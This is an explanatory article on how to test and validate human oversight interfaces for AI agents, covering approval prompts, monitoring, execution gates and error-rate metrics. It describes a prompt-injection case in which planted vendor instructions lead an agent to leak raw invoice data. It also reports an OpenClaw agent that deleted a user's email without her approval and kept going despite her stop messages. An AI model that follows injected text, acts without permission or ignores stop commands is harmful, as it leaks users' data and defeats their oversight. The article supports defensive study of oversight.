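# Testing human oversight of AI agents: how an approval or monitoring interface becomes a validated safeguard

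## What is an oversight interface for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model can act on a computer as well as write text. It can send email, edit files, fill in web forms and buy things on a person's behalf. An oversight interface is the set of screens and controls through which a person approves, watches, stops or reviews what the agent does. Many agent products rely on one as a safeguard, on the assumption that a person who can see and stop a harmful action will do so. That assumption may hold for some interfaces and fail for others, and the way to find out is to have people use each interface and measure how often they stop harmful actions.

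### Agents, tool calls and outside effects

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. A tool is a function that the model can invoke, such as a database query or a file transfer. Each invocation is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the arguments to run it with.

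*Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, gives a simple example. A tool named get_weather takes one argument, a location. The model picks the tool and fills in "New York". The client, which is the application the user has open, sends the call to the server that runs the tool. The server returns a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies, the client passes this to the model, and the model decides what to do next. An agent may repeat this loop many times in a single task.

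Oversight is worth the effort because agents can take actions that "affect external state", which NIST uses to mean persistent changes outside the agent system itself. Sending a payment or deleting a folder makes such a change, but looking up the weather doesn't. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, points out that a mistake in a chat often remains only wrong text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. A call that only reads can still leak information, because it sends its arguments to a server that somebody else may run. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the client show the user a tool's inputs before calling the tool.

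Some agents have no special tool for the job and use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Chen and colleagues observe that a click has little meaning by itself but can still confirm a destructive operation. A shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) packs many steps into one line. It is often easier to log than a series of clicks, and it usually gives the agent more direct control over files and networks. Reviewers need the screenshot to understand a click recorded as screen coordinates, and those who don't write shell commands may not understand them.

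The Model Context Protocol specification states that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The specification uses "MUST" for requirements, such as the rule that servers validate their inputs. It leaves the design of the interface to whoever builds the application.

### Four forms of oversight

Builders have used that freedom to design four forms of oversight interface, which differ mainly in when the person gets involved: before the work starts, before a particular action, while the agent works, or after it has finished.

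Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a plan mode in which the agent explores by reading files and running commands, then writes a plan. In ordinary sessions, it can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user sees the plan as text and can rewrite it in an editor, send it back with comments, or approve it. When approving it, they choose whether to check each edit as it comes or let the agent proceed without routine prompts. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement in a rival coding tool. The user approves the plan before the agent does the work, and the agent may run into situations the plan doesn't cover. Small design choices matter too. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab leaves plan mode when no prompt is open and approves the plan when one is.

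The form most people have met is the approval prompt, or confirmation, which is a request that a person allow or refuse one pending action. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that works in a browser on a remote computer. The agent is supposed to pause and ask for confirmation in the chat before it does something that could be hard to reverse or that would commit the user financially or legally, such as making a payment. By default, it also asks before it visits a new website. Users can let ChatGPT vet the addresses instead, or turn the question off altogether (which OpenAI advises against), but permission to visit a site doesn't include permission to buy something there.

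Products differ widely in what triggers an approval prompt. In the Manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the trigger is the type of action, and the agent stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In a preview feature of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, the model's own behaviour triggers the request. The reviewer gets an email and types Yes or No; if nobody answers, the run stays paused and then stops at a set time. Microsoft warns that a request may not appear when a person would have wanted one, and that customers should not treat the feature as a fail-safe. This is a serious limit, because a reviewer can only refuse requests that reach them. Interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code now start by default in "auto mode", where a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

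One example of live watching is auto browse, a feature of Google's Chrome browser in which the Gemini model carries out a task in a browser tab. According to 9to5Google (2026), a glow surrounds the tab and a side panel lists the steps as they happen. The user can press Stop, or press "Take over task", do some steps by hand and then give the task back. Auto browse also includes other forms of oversight. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan before the task starts, and sending messages and submitting web forms are among the actions that should bring up a confirmation.

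Google's help page calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk, and holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. Yet 9to5Google reports that the user can visit other sites while the agent works. The AI Ultra subscription also allows up to 200 tasks a day, and a user is unlikely to watch them all. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer, so the user can no longer watch it live and oversight depends on the confirmations.

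The last form is review of the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) uses "trace" for the information an agent system gives about its progress, including planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. In Copilot Studio, a reviewer can open a finished run and page through its screenshots in order. The screenshots appear beside the type, screen position and time of each action, the websites and applications the agent opened, and the credentials it used. Microsoft describes this as a tool for operations, security and compliance teams, who can also export the log. Microsoft keeps the detailed log for seven days by default, though an administrator can extend that indefinitely, and the system stores a more basic transcript separately.

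A trace usually combines records of what happened, such as screenshots and time stamps, with the model's explanation of its actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which such explanations did not match the underlying process. A reviewer who reads the trace after the run cannot prevent anything in it, but can correct the result or change the agent's permissions for next time. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can undo the effects of the run.

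A single product can combine all four. Magentic-UI, the research system Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used in their studies, lets users edit the plan, approve irreversible actions, take over the live browser, and review screenshots and summaries at the end.

### Gates that don't ask anyone

An execution gate is software that blocks an action by rule, without asking a person. Claude Code has a simple version, in which a user or an administrator can write a deny rule for a tool. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that otherwise bypasses permission checks. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, written for developers who build their own agents, shows how a gate and an approval prompt work together. The modes and rules decide the cases they cover, and a function the developer supplies handles the rest at run time, for instance by asking a user.

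A gate applies its rules the same way every time, which people don't, but somebody has to foresee each harm and write a rule against it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is partly a gate and partly a reviewer. It blocks actions without asking the user, as a gate does, but it relies on a model's judgement, and Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety. When a product has both a gate and an approval prompt, a low count of harmful actions doesn't show that the person caught any of them, so a test of the interface has to separate the gate's effect from the person's.

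### The invoice case

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of approval prompts, gives an example of the problem a reviewer faces. An agent has to reconcile a company's invoices from its suppliers and then report to an outside auditor. The user's instruction is that the auditor should get "summary totals only". The agent reads several documents, including a note from a vendor in which someone has hidden instructions. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text planted in material it reads as if the user had written it. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

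Every part of that request looks fine. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. But the action is forbidden because of the file's history together with something the user said at the start, and the request contains neither. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the pending action to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the action itself, as when the agent proposes to send the file to a prohibited address.

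If the agent had asked the user to approve a plan, the plan would have been something like "reconcile the invoices, write up the totals, send them to the auditor". The user would have been right to approve it, since the agent hadn't yet opened the vendor's note. A prompt before the send would have shown a permitted tool and a familiar name. If the product also asked before every file write, the user could have objected to the copying, but it would have appeared as one routine write among others. Someone watching live could have stopped the agent at that same step, provided they were looking at the time and understood what they saw. A reviewer who opened a complete trace the next morning would have all the facts, but the auditor would already have the rows.

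An ordinary gate does no better, because a rule about recipients allows the auditor as a recipient. Hossain and colleagues built a more elaborate gate that tracks what each file came from. It treats everything the agent drew on when writing a file as an ancestor of that file, even if the agent didn't copy it word for word. An honest file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so the gate has to check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" rather than "violation", and in its cautious setting the gate blocks both.

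The same problem arises with stored data other than files. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests that servers refer to such data by opaque identifiers, so a call that adds an item to a shopping basket may identify the basket only by a code like bsk_a1b2c3. A reviewer who sees the exact arguments of that call can't tell from them what the basket already holds.

### Terms used in studies of reviewers

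Studies of oversight interfaces use terms from experimental psychology. A participant is a person who takes part in the study, usually as the reviewer. A control condition is a setup, such as a plain approval prompt, that researchers compare with a new design.

In a between-subjects design, which Hossain and colleagues used with four interfaces, each participant uses only one interface and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses all the interfaces and the researchers compare each person's results across them. Within-subjects studies generally need fewer people, because differences in skill between participants have little effect on the comparison. But participants carry what they learn from one interface to the next, so someone who has caught the raw invoice rows once will probably check the attachment every time after that.

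A seeded error is a fault that researchers plant so they can score whether a participant catches it. In a study of the invoice case, report.csv is the seeded error, and the researchers know in advance that the right answer is to refuse. Prevalence is the share of requests or outputs that are harmful or wrong. It was one half in the study by Hossain and colleagues, which yields plenty of data per participant but is presumably far higher than a user would encounter in ordinary work.

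In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher or a script plays the agent, while the participant uses what looks like a working system. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that earlier research on agents often used this method because the necessary technology wasn't always available. Working agents now exist, but the method is still useful because a script can produce the same fault at the same step for every participant. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran a real agent in their first study, so they had to rely on tasks that sometimes caused errors. However, a script may have no sensible reply when a participant does something unplanned, such as asking the agent what is in a file.

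## What separates a proposed interface from a validated safeguard?

An oversight interface prevents a harm only if five things happen in order. Evidence that something is wrong has to reach the screen. The person has to notice it, understand what it means, and decide to refuse or stop the action. That decision then has to take effect before the agent does the damage. The designers of a proposed interface have reasons to expect all five. A validated safeguard is an oversight arrangement that testing has shown to reduce specified harms by a stated amount, for stated users, agents and conditions.

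### The chain and its arithmetic

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions. In 90% of cases the screen shows enough to tell that something is wrong, which leaves 900. The reviewer notices the evidence in 80% of those, or 720, and understands it in 90% of those, or 648. They then decide correctly 95% of the time, which gives about 616 refusals, and 99% of the refusals take effect in time. The interface stops about 609 harmful actions out of 1,000:

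0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.61

No single link looks alarming, but together they let 39% of the harmful actions through. Noticing is the weakest link at 80%, so the interface could stop at most 80% of harms even if the other four links were perfect. If all five links were equally strong, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time for the interface to stop 95% of harms.

Each percentage is conditional on the links before it. The 90% for understanding applies to cases the reviewer has already noticed, and it may not hold for the rest. Suppose a designer adds a red highlight, and reviewers now notice the evidence whenever it is on the screen. Putting 100% for noticing into the old calculation gives a total of 76%. But the 180 cases they used to miss are probably also harder to understand. If reviewers understand only half of them, the total is 69%. So a designer who changes one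 link has to test the whole chain again.

A single broken link can also make the others irrelevant. In the invoice case, a plain approval prompt doesn't show any of the file's history, so the first link is close to zero for that kind of harm, and a more careful reviewer would make almost no difference.

Any figure for harms stopped needs to be reported with the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that reviewers refuse. A reviewer who refuses every request will stop nearly every harm that reaches them without noticing any of it, and will also make the agent useless.

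### A stop message that didn't stop the agent

The last link can fail completely. In February 2026, Summer Yue lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* identifies her as Director of Alignment at Meta. People can run OpenClaw on their own computers and message it through chat apps. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts about the incident and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

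Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent compresses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. By her account, the agent lost her instruction in the process and began deleting. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. (She also told another user that she had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed some, so compaction may not be the whole explanation.)

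Yue had seen the deletions, understood them and made the right decision within about a minute, but it had no effect, probably because of how OpenClaw handles messages. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists the exact phrases that abort a run. By default, any other message sent during a run only steers it, meaning the model takes the message into account at its next step and keeps working.

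OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software used to recognise a much shorter list, made up of the command /stop and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt). None of Yue's three messages matches any of these. If her copy used the short list, "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have halted the agent, though "stop" alone would have. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop commands (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, and it isn't clear which version she was running, so the connection to her case is an inference.

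The case also involves the first link. Yue wanted the agent to ask before acting, but no request for approval ever reached her. Her rule was a sentence in the conversation, so the agent could lose it along with the rest. Huang (2026) similarly argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the interface did not treat her constraint as durable. An execution gate on deleting email would not have depended on whether the agent retained her rule.

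### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
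- **Self-control:** they can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who has to correct an unfair ranking and also invite only the best-looking candidates may have a conflict here.

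Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", which are controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a malfunctioning stop button. Yue's messages from her phone fit that description, unless the word "stop" would have worked. In that case, she had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because she didn't know which message to send. The diagnosis affects the remedy. A company can teach users the right word or make the software accept the words people use in a panic. OpenClaw did the latter.

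Some working conditions can both help and harm oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they must file a report each time they overrule the system, they may let a doubtful output pass because they can't explain what is wrong with it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this work. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They divide oversight into monitoring, which has three preconditions, and intervention, which has two. These correspond roughly to the links in the chain:

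| Link | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches the screen | Epistemic access | Information availability |
| Person notices it | Epistemic access, self-control | Information detection |
| Person understands it | Epistemic access | Information interpretation |
| Person decides rightly | Self-control, fitting intentions | Oversight capability (willingness) |
| Decision takes effect in time | Causal power | Oversight capability (authority, skill), intervention feasibility |

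The last two rows match less closely. Oversight capability covers the authority, skill and willingness to act, while feasibility depends on whether the action is available at that moment and what would be lost by taking it. A reviewer may have permission to halt an agent but hesitate because doing so would spoil a day's work.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, such as refusing a single payment, from what they call systemic oversight, such as reading a month of records and then changing how the system works. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting agents, and that such systems might need guardrails in place before deployment.

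The two papers differ most in what they count as effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues define it by the four conditions, at least some of which someone could judge by inspecting the product and the job. Gaube and colleagues assess it by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which nobody can determine from the design alone. The 61% figure is not weighted by severity, so if the actions that get through are the most harmful ones, the interface prevents much less than 61% of the damage.

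### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Each of these four claims about an oversight interface needs its own evidence: that people like it, that they can use it, that it works under test conditions, and that it reduces harm in use.

An approval prompt designed for the invoice case might show where each file came from. A researcher can ask people to rate the prompt to find out whether they like it, and can test whether they can use it by watching whether they find the file history and refuse a request without help. Neither result shows that they will catch the raw invoice rows. To test that, the researcher has to include the rows as a seeded error and compare how often people refuse the request with this prompt and with a plain one. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that fewer auditors at real firms receive data they shouldn't have, because harmful requests are probably rarer at work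 and reviewers there have other things to do.

People may like an interface that doesn't make them safer, or dislike one that does. Sterz and colleagues describe research in which people had to think about a case for some time before making a final decision. This seems to have partly countered anchoring, the pull of the system's answer on a person's judgement, but people accepted the system less. A company that chose its interface by satisfaction scores would probably have rejected that design.

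Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a possible gap in responsibility between two designated overseers. This is good evidence that the template helps people plan, but it doesn't show that people overseeing those systems catch more errors.

Only the last two claims are about safety. A test can validate an interface for conditions like those of the test, but how far the result applies to ordinary use is a separate question.

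### What a validation claim has to specify

A complete claim includes a hazard, users, an agent, a workload, a comparison and a threshold. Here is an example with invented numbers: "Accounts staff with an hour's training, supervising version 3 of this agent at up to 40 requests a day, approve no more than 5% of requests that would send confidential data to the wrong person, compared with 30% when they use a plain approval prompt." If any of these elements is missing, readers can easily assume the test covered more than it did.

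The hazard matters because a prompt that exposes a prohibited address may be no help when the problem lies in a file's history. The users matter because overseers need different skills in different jobs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives two examples: overseeing autonomous vehicles requires long periods of vigilance, and overseeing hiring requires training in ethical reasoning. The agent matters because the next update may change it, and the new version may make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to recognise. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test, whether after system updates or changes of staff.

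Workload includes the number of requests, the time available for each, the share that are harmful and the size of the task. Yue had in effect tested her instruction on the toy inbox, where it worked. But that inbox didn't trigger compaction, so the test didn't expose the fault.

A rate is hard to judge without a comparison. Stopping 80% of harmful actions is a large improvement if a plain approval prompt stops 30%, but a small one if it stops 78%. Testers can measure what the reviewer adds by comparing against a setup with no reviewer, and what the new design adds by comparing against a plain approval prompt. If the product also has an execution gate, it should be the same in both conditions being compared.

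Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to settle how much is enough in a given setting. Somebody has to set that threshold, preferably before seeing the results. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, people could justify any approach to oversight as the best possible one. They also doubt that checklists alone can establish effectiveness. OpenClaw had stop words all along, which shows why checking off an item such as "there is a stop button" isn't enough.

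### Who has to show that it works?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green argues that institutions should show that people can oversee a government algorithm before requiring them to do so. Sterz and colleagues describe his argument and the research behind it. Green reviewed 41 policy documents and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. Such policies assume that a person will catch the algorithm's mistakes, but studies suggest that people often over-rely on automated outputs and miss errors, or trust themselves too much and overrule correct outputs. Training and confidence scores don't consistently help. The presence of a person can also make a flawed system look acceptable.

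For agents, this would mean that a company that calls its product safe because users approve every payment should have some evidence that users refuse bad payments. Companies publish little evidence of any kind. According to Huang, the MIT AI Agent Index examined 30 leading agents and found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 and no third-party testing for 23. Those counts cover safety testing in general, so published tests of the people who supervise these agents are presumably even rarer.

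An unproven check may still be better than none. If the agent is going to act anyway, a reviewer who stops one harmful action in five is better than no reviewer, and waiting for a trial means going without that reviewer. The evidence on human oversight is also mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators identified the errors of automated systems. They also describe a method in which the machine offers a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. Researchers have shown that, on certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from that set.

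The reply works if the check adds a chance of stopping harm and changes nothing else, but that condition often fails. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. It can also shift responsibility onto a person who had no real means of preventing the harm. This concern applies to agents now, since Google already holds users responsible for its browser agent's mistakes.

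A check can also change how much people let the agent do. Suppose a company lets an agent make 100 payments a month with no reviewer, and 2 of them are harmful. It then adds an approval prompt that stops 30% of harmful payments, feels safer, and lets the agent make 200. The agent now proposes 4 harmful payments a month, and on average 2.8 go through, up from 2. If reviewers stop a share s of harmful actions and the company multiplies the agent's work by k, harm increases whenever k(1 − s) is greater than 1, assuming the extra work is as risky as the old. With an interface that stops 61% of harmful actions, the agent's work can grow about 2.6 times before harm exceeds its original level, compared with 1.25 times for one that stops 20%. A company that hasn't measured s can't tell whether its prompt has reduced or increased total harm.

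So the reply is a good reason to keep an unproven prompt, but not to give an agent more freedom because of it. Green's demand seems right for the second case. However, Langer and colleagues note that empirical tests take expertise and money, and that their results may not transfer to other settings. A small firm can't run a trial for every prompt, so it seems fair to ask for more evidence where the agent could do more damage. Until that evidence exists, a firm can keep the prompt and give the agent only the permissions the firm would accept if the user approved every request.

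## What should a study measure?

A study of an oversight interface should mainly measure whether people stop unsafe requests and let safe ones through. Researchers often record how long people take, how hard the work feels and how confident they are. These measures help explain a result, but people can work quickly, easily and confidently while approving harmful actions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also defines effective oversight by its effect on outcomes, such as preventing or mitigating harm.

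### Two error rates

The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that reviewers approve. A reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0%, so a study also has to report the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that reviewers refuse. A reviewer who refuses 30% of requests at random will approve about 70% of the unsafe ones and refuse about 30% of the safe ones. The two rates add up to about 100% for any reviewer who guesses, so reviewers are distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones only if the sum is clearly lower than that.

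Research on phishing (scam emails that pose as genuine ones) already counts both kinds of error. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built a 40-item test that scores the genuine emails people misjudge as well as the phishing they miss. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counts both when people supervise an AI agent. The study had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 necessary for the task and 7 overreach. Yan reports both the share of overreach blocked and the share of necessary actions completed, because a design could block more overreach by blocking more of everything.

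Both rates depend on which requests the researchers decide are unsafe. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants who had to approve each action individually, 30 allowed that call. Yan scored these approvals as failures, though many travellers would presumably be glad of the call. Only 7 participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, which could do real harm. An average over all seven actions gives the two mistakes the same weight, so a study should also report results for each type of harm.

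Yan also checked whether the outcomes matched preferences that participants stated beforehand, a different standard from what the task required. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, raise a similar issue about unfair outputs. Researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can score whether anyone detected a breach of it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

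An interface can lower the unsafe approval rate by helping people recognise unsafe requests, or by making them more willing to refuse requests in general. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose using it to study human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

The theory assumes that each request arouses some degree of suspicion. Unsafe requests arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some safe requests look worse than some unsafe ones. The reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a personal cut-off. If refusal counts as detection, the hit rate H is the share of unsafe requests refused, or 100% minus the unsafe approval rate. The false-alarm rate F is the false refusal rate. Two formulas then describe the reviewer:

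d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first result, d′ ("d-prime"), is the reviewer's sensitivity. It is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by unsafe requests and the average aroused by safe ones, and it is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the criterion, the position of the reviewer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. The reviewer leans towards approving if c is positive and towards refusing if it is negative.

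A hypothetical reviewer catches 80% of unsafe requests and refuses 10% of safe ones. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. If a stern on-screen warning makes the reviewer more suspicious of every request, they might catch 95% of unsafe requests and refuse about 32% of safe ones. Unsafe approvals would fall from 20% to 5%, but d′ would still be 2.12. The warning would only have moved the cut-off, to a c of −0.58, and telling the reviewer to refuse more often could have had the same effect.

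The same calculation can be applied to data from Hossain and colleagues, who gave one group of 20 people a conventional approval prompt. A second group of 20 saw a fuller prompt that added the exact arguments of the call, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier events. The first group approved 55% of unsafe requests and refused 8.3% of safe ones, while the second approved 32.5% and refused 12.5%. The formulas give a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.75 for the plain prompt, and a d′ of 1.60 and a c of 0.35 for the fuller one. People with the fuller prompt were therefore better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and also readier to refuse. If the plain-prompt group had refused 12.5% of safe requests with the same sensitivity, it would have approved about 46% of the unsafe ones. At an equal false refusal rate, the fuller prompt therefore reduces unsafe approvals by about 13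 percentage points rather than 22.5. These figures are rough because they pool the decisions of everyone in each group.

A study that reports only how often overseers miss errors, or only how often they reject correct recommendations, can miss a large effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, rather than people, as overseers of another model's recommendations. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the amount of claimed checking in the accompanying trace. The overseers caught nearly every planted error regardless of the trace. But as the traces became more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. It is unknown whether people would react the same way.

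Near-perfect hit rates cause a technical problem, because z(100%) is infinite. Analysts usually add half a hit to the count and one to the number of requests. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, writes the correction out:

H* = (hits + 0.5) / (N + 1)

If a reviewer refuses all 20 unsafe requests, H* is 97.6%. If they also refuse all 20 safe requests, both rates are 97.6% and d′ is zero, as it should be. But the correction also makes z(H*) depend on the length of the test: a perfect record gives 1.98 over 20 requests and 2.81 over 200. A useful test therefore needs unsafe requests that are hard enough for reviewers to miss some.

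The teammate study also offered a "Not sure" answer and excluded those responses from the calculation. If reviewers can ask the agent for more information instead of deciding, studies of approval prompts also have to choose whether to exclude those responses. Sign conventions for c differ too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting the AI's advice as the positive response, so a negative c means a person tends to accept.

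A single d′ can also hide differences between types of violation. With a plain prompt, a transfer to a prohibited address may look very suspicious, while the raw invoice rows don't look suspicious at all. An average wouldn't accurately describe either case, which is another reason to report each type of harm separately.

### What prevalence does to the numbers

Neither error rate reveals how often a refusal is correct, because that also depends on how common unsafe requests are. If p is their prevalence, the share of refusals that are correct is:

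pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose the invented reviewer, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, takes part in a study with 500 unsafe and 500 safe requests. They refuse 400 of the unsafe requests and 50 of the safe ones, so 89% of their refusals are correct. Now suppose the same reviewer works in an office where one request in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 100,000 requests, they refuse 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 80 of their 10,070 refusals are correct, which is under 1%. They block about 125 safe requests for each unsafe one they stop.

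This assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way in both places, although people may well respond differently when unsafe requests are rare. Even so, ordinary use is demanding. If the hit rate stayed at 80%, the false refusal rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.08% for half of the refusals at the office to be correct. That corresponds to a d′ of about 4.0.

The prevalence of harmful actions can also change who scores higher on overall accuracy. In the balanced study, the reviewer decides correctly 85% of the time, and someone who approves everything is right 50% of the time. At the office, the reviewer is right about 90% of the time, but someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time while stopping no harmful actions. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor main measure for a safeguard against rare harm.

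*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best cut-off for refusing a request depends on how common unsafe requests are, how well the reviewer can tell them from safe ones (d′), and the harm or benefit of each outcome. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the reviewer has a d′ of 2.12, and approving an unsafe request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. The best cut-off is then almost exactly midway between the average safe request and the average unsafe one, and the reviewer catches 86% of unsafe requests and refuses 14% of safe ones. If an unsafe approval does only ten times as much harm, the best policy is to let about 87% of unsafe requests through, because catching more would add false refusals that do more harm than they prevent. A bank and a calendar app may therefore reasonably want different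 behaviour from equally skilled reviewers. If researchers publish both error rates, each organisation can weigh them by the harm each error would do in its own setting.

### Comprehension, time, workload and confidence

Hossain and colleagues also collected four other measures that are common in this research. The plain prompt and the full log compare as follows:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Full log |
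|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 32.5% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 76.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 38.6 s |
| Workload (raw NASA-TLX) | 27.3 | 44.3 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.164 |

A company that chose its interface by speed and ease of use would pick the plain prompt, even though people using it approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

A comprehension test asks reviewers about the request in front of them, such as where an attachment came from or who will receive it. It checks the step between noticing evidence and deciding what to do, so it can help explain why an interface failed. If reviewers answer correctly and still approve unsafe requests, better wording probably won't fix the problem. But testing reviewers' comprehension can't replace measuring their decisions, and the questions may prompt them to look at things they would otherwise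 have skipped.

Decision time measures the burden an interface places on the user. It doesn't reliably measure care, since a reviewer may approve quickly because the display is clear or because they didn't read it. Researchers also need to count all the time a design takes. In Yan's study, people who wrote permission rules in advance saw about 11 approval prompts instead of 18. Once Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the overall time saving was too uncertain to rely on.

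NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, is a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Its six items cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. The "raw" version is a plain average of the six ratings. A high score may mean that people will tire of an interface or look for ways around it. A low score may mean that the interface does part of the reviewer's work or that the reviewer isn't checking properly. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these two cases, so a workload score means little without the error rates.

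The Brier score compares people's confidence with their results. Reviewers say how sure they are of each decision. The score is the average squared difference between their stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Researchers often use the Brier score to measure calibration, meaning whether people who say they are 80% sure turn out to be right 80% of the time. However, the score also improves when people make better decisions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers were right 68.3% of the time with the plain prompt and 77.5% with the log. Reviewers who always stated those levels of confidence would have scored 0.217 and 0.174, close to the actual 0.210 and 0.164, so better decisions may account for almost all of the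 improvement with the log. A plot of stated confidence against actual accuracy would test calibration more directly. The Brier score has the same weakness as accuracy when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a person who approves everything and is always 99.9% sure gets an almost perfect score of 0.001.

Confidence alone is a poor guide to how accurately people judge. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions, which are short checks that a program's output should pass. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than good explanations did.

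### The coding-agent study

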